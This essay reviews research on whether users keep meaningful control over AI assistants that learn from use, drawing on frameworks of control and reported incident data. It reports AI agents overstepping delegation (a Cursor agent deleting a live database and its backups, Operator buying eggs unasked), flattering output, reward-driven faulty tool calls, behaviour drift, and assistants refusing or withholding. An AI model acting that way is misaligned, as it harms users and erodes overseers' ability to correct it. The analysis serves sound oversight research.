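A user may not need to foresee an assistant's actions to control it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In one of their examples, a delivery company sets its drivers' routes and can offer them a bonus for meeting a target, but it doesn't steer the trucks. The company controls whether parcels arrive even though it can't foresee every turn of the wheel. On this view, a user needs to foresee only the result.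 That seems right for booking train tickets, but less so when people care how the assistant gets the result. Someone who asks an assistant to settle a quarrel with a neighbour may care about the wording of the message as much as the settlement.

A stable link can also make results less predictable. Suppose "wake me for my train" always sets an alarm for 6.30, and the railway moves the train from 7.30 to 7.10. The user knows exactly when the alarm will ring but misses the train. An assistant that checks the timetable might ring at an unexpected time, but early enough for the user to catch the train. However, people can learn a stable link by trial. After ten mornings at 6.30, the user can be confident about the eleventh, whereas ten good results from an assistant that is still changing are weaker evidence.

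Whether learning changes the link between a request and the assistant's response depends on whether the request is taken to be the customer's speech or the recogniser's text. When Alexa learned to replace "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons", it responded differently to the same recognised text. But the customer had said "Imagine Dragons" all along, and that spoken request now worked more often. The same method also gave people the wrong Lil Wayne album, so learning can strengthen the link or break it, and customers couldn't tell in advance which it would do.

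Makers of today's assistants seldom tell users what has changed, but they could. Bhatt and Mayer (2026), who did no user study, assert in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* that users often can't understand how an AI system interprets their input. They propose showing the interpretation with each suggestion. A designer might see that the software plans to enlarge a button because she said "resize" while looking and pointing at it, and could then accept, change or reject the plan. This would help with single commands but wouldn't explain a change in a model's weights. Even the maker may misjudge such a change, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

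The argument is therefore too general. It is most convincing when the user needs to predict the action itself and the maker can't or won't explain what has changed.

### Predictable actions and predictable outcomes

A good human secretary is the best example of how someone can control an assistant without predicting its every action. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) describes a bad secretary who buys the wrong tickets, gets the wrong visa and overspends, so that the employer has to check everything, and a good one who finds ingenious ways to make the employer's life easier. The employer often can't guess which flight the good secretary will book, but can count on arriving on time. Maes made a similar point about her car mechanic in her debate with Shneiderman.

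Suppose a new secretary always books the first flight of the day. After a year, the secretary also considers connections, prices and how the employer copes with early starts. The figures are illustrative:

| Out of 100 trips | New secretary | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Employer correctly guesses the flight | 100 | 40 |
| Employer arrives on time, rested and within budget | 70 | 95 |

Learning makes a secretary's actions harder to predict but makes it easier to predict how things will turn out. An employer who cares about the trip rather than the flight number has therefore gained control. The toolbar experiment by Gajos and colleagues gives this argument some support, since accuracy mattered more than predictability on several measures, although mistakes in the experiment had almost no consequences.

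However, the employer also decides whether to praise, promote or dismiss the secretary. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the employer sets both constraints and incentives. The user of a commercial assistant can usually set constraints, such as a spending limit, but the maker chooses the reward that trains the model. The user can therefore infer less from an assistant's long run of good outcomes than from a secretary's, because the maker can change the reward without consulting the user.

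### When the secretary comparison fails

Rare requests are one weak point. Suppose an assistant succeeds with 96 per cent of routine requests and 50 per cent of unusual ones, and that 98 requests in 100 are routine. A user who knows only its overall success rate, about 95 per cent, will be far too confident when they first ask for something unusual, such as a visa for a country they have never visited. A conscientious secretary would say they had never done this before. Training might teach an assistant to do the same, though Composer asked too many questions, which shows that this can go wrong.

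People also change their minds, which Kuilman and colleagues call preference drift. Suppose a traveller has chosen window seats on 30 flights and now wants the aisle. An assistant that follows the majority of all past choices would switch only after 31 aisle seats. One that counts only the last five flights would switch after three, but it would also switch if the traveller took the aisle three times because of a sore knee. No formula can get both cases right from the seats alone, because the traveller makes the same three choices in each.

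The traveller could settle the matter by saying which it is, provided the assistant gives the new statement priority. Bhatt and Mayer leave open how a system should balance learned preferences against new signals that conflict with them. In Yang's experiments, models altered or withheld text that went against an earlier conversation, which suggests that makers can't assume an assistant will put the new statement first.

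High average reliability isn't enough when a single error can do serious harm. An assistant that saves ten minutes on each of 99 bookings saves 16.5 hours in total, but that doesn't make up for a mistake in the hundredth that causes someone to miss a parent's funeral. For a trip like that, the user has good reason to check the booking itself.

A secretary learns mainly from the person they work for, whereas Alexa, GPT-4o and Composer learned from many users. Suppose 90 in 100 customers want a smaller medicine order and ten need the full one. If the assistant switches everyone from the full order to the smaller one, the share of correct orders rises from 10 to 90 per cent, but none of the ten who need the full order get it any more. Learning from other people makes outcomes more predictable for users who resemble the majority, and users often can't tell whether they do.

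### Tracking and tracing

The philosophical standard of meaningful human control doesn't require predicting each action. It came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where people wanted someone to remain answerable for life-and-death decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave an influential account of it in 2018, adapting Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for what they do. Kuilman and colleagues explain that the account has two conditions.

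The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to change when those reasons change. The tracing condition requires that what the system did can be traced to at least one person who understands the technology and its social significance, and who can reasonably be held responsible. That person needn't be in control at the time. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car but is still responsible for having got drunk and driven.

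Learning can help an assistant track its user's reasons. Once the baby in the OpenClaw example slept well, the rule in the user's file against bookings before ten was still stable and easy to read, but the agent's behaviour no longer responded to the user's reasons. Wanting to sleep late is not a weighty moral reason, but the tracking test works the same way. An assistant that noticed the change would have tracked the user's reasons better, but its behaviour would have been harder to predict from the file.

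Learning makes it harder to trace an assistant's behavior to someone responsible for it. No engineer chose Alexa's individual rewrites, and the customers whose corrections produced them weren't trying to teach it anything. Amazon's engineers could still be responsible because they chose to let the system learn this way, much as a drunk driver is responsible for the decision to drink. But that holds only if they understood what might go wrong. Cursor's engineers approved each new version of Composer, yet at first they didn't know that the reward they used to train it encouraged broken tool calls.

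The two conditions also don't guarantee that the user has control. Kuilman and colleagues imagine an assistant that refuses to offer plane tickets because other people's wishes outweigh the traveller's. The traveller doesn't have meaningful control over that assistant, though someone else may. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it exercised control that no individual user had.

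### Duties and personalisation

To make the idea practical, Siebert and colleagues proposed four design properties in 2023. Kuilman and colleagues apply them to personal assistants:

| Design property | What it means for a personal assistant |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral domain and stays within it | The user knows what the assistant should and shouldn't do |
| People and the system understand each other and the situation in compatible ways | The user can follow what the assistant is doing and ask about it |
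| The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system | The user or someone else can watch its decisions and step in |
| Each action links to a person who is aware of their responsibility | The user knows where a course of action is leading and what will follow from it |

These properties are hard to apply because nobody has settled what a personal assistant is for. Its duties depend on its tasks, which could range from ordering flowers to negotiating a job. A greedy assistant might accept a well-paid job with no future, and if everyone's assistant bargained greedily, everyone could end up worse off. But if an assistant also looked after other people's interests, its user could disclaim responsibility for a bad decision by saying it served the greater good.

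Because the assistant learns, a list of duties drawn up at purchase may not fit what it does a year later. The AI Act's approach of planning permitted changes in advance could help, but it applies to few personal assistants.

Personalisation affects who is responsible. According to Kuilman and colleagues, a user who has shaped a highly personal assistant may be more at fault for its mistakes, while the designer is more at fault for an impersonal one. This seems too hard on users, who do much of the shaping without meaning to. Today's products also mix personal and impersonal parts. ChatGPT combines one person's memories with weights that everyone shares, so it can be hard to tell which led to a bad answer.

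### Old habits or an idealised user

The third problem, idealisation, is whether an assistant should follow what users choose now or what they would choose if they were better informed and had more time to think.

Suppose Nadia has accepted 36 of her last 40 invitations to give talks. She is now exhausted but hasn't told her assistant. An assistant that copies her past choices keeps accepting because her acceptance rate is 90 per cent. If it accepts ten more invitations and counts them as her choices, the rate rises to 46 out of 50, or 92 per cent. The assistant is easy to understand, but it treats its own decisions as evidence of what Nadia wants.

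Another assistant infers from Nadia's cancelled dinners and late-night emails that a rested Nadia would want fewer talks, and it declines an invitation to speak in Lisbon. It may be right, but it based the decision on hundreds of small signals, so Nadia can't easily tell whether it inferred her wishes correctly or mistook a week of flu for burnout. She might let a bad decision stand because she assumes the assistant's judgment is better than hers, but if she questions every refusal, she loses the time the assistant was supposed to save.

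Kuilman and colleagues see little way around this because they doubt that checking an inferred preference could be much easier than working it out. That seems too pessimistic. The assistant may need months of data to suspect that Nadia wants fewer talks, but she can answer "Do you want to give at most one talk a month?" in seconds. Her answer would give the assistant a rule that she understands and can change. Asking won't work for preferences that can't be put into a sentence, and she might agree without thinking, but it would cover many ordinary cases.

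Their paper is a philosophical argument without data, and they call their own description of these assistants speculative. They conclude that too many questions remain open to turn meaningful human control into firm design requirements, but they do not conclude that such control is impossible.

### Four ways to lose control

Chin and colleagues' definition also helps explain how a user can lose control even if the assistant never defies them. They argue that control requires four things and can fail if any one of them does.

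To have meaningful control over a learning assistant, users must be able to set goals and change them, which they can't do if the assistant keeps following their old ones. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If the assistant changes overnight without notice, they may not realize there is anything to respond to. Finally, everything that works for them must have goals sufficiently aligned with their own. A model that learns to earn thumbs-up ratings may be pursuing a poor substitute for what its users want.

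The remaining requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever interferes with control, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A boiler may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but that doesn't help if its settings always keep it below full power. Similarly, Claude Code's users could refuse any command it showed them, but they rarely did.

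This framework is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often users lose control in any of these ways. It also lets the people who set the goal decide what "reliably" means. That is reasonable for a company with delivery targets, but most people have never decided how often their assistant can acceptably get something wrong.

### The record of failures

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 real incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. An incident could count under several kinds. They also recorded whether the person was involved in each step (low autonomy) or the agent worked by itself between check-ins (high autonomy).

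| Failure | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | |
| Unclear that it is an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| User can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
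| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| No chance to stop a visible failure | 60 | 54 |
| Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependence on the agent | 54 | 5 |

Drift, the category closest to learning from use, appears in about 8 per cent of the incidents. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay became racist and abusive within 16 hours of release as it adapted to hostile users. In another, customers of an office vending business run by Claude talked it into cutting prices to zero and giving goods away over three weeks, until the business went broke. Both agents adapted to people who didn't share their owners' aims, which fits the worry about learning from others.

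Many of the other failures don't require any learning, so users who refused all learning would still be exposed to them. For example, a Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas a version that could only report prices would have given him a list.

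These figures can't show how common each failure is, because they cover only incidents that became public. Drift may be especially underreported, because an assistant that gradually orders too little usually doesn't make news the way a deleted database does. The search also missed cases, probably roughly 230 in all, since 23 of 280 randomly chosen records that it had passed over belonged in the study.

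### Students who wanted adaptation and control

Users may not see adaptation and control as alternatives. For *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a design workshop in which 18 graduate students used ChatGPT for a programming or writing task, with and without ChatWise. Members of the research team had developed ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on people's prompts to make them think more for themselves.

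Most of the students wanted ChatWise's advice to adapt automatically to their knowledge and task, and also wanted to control how it adapted. One complained that the feedback was too basic. Another followed its advice to break a problem into steps, but it still flagged the smaller requests as too direct. Both students felt that the software was getting in their way because it had not sufficiently considered what they knew or had already done.

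The study is small, and its participants had backgrounds related to AI or design. The tasks were short, and nobody built or tested the students' proposals. The study is therefore evidence of what some technically minded people ask for, but it doesn't show that they could have both in practice.

One group proposed giving students two ways to control ChatWise. Students could state their level of experience in a setting, and they could like or dislike individual pieces of feedback so that ChatWise would learn what they found useful. The setting lets a student say directly what should change, whereas ChatWise has to infer whether a dislike was about the difficulty, tone or timing of the advice.
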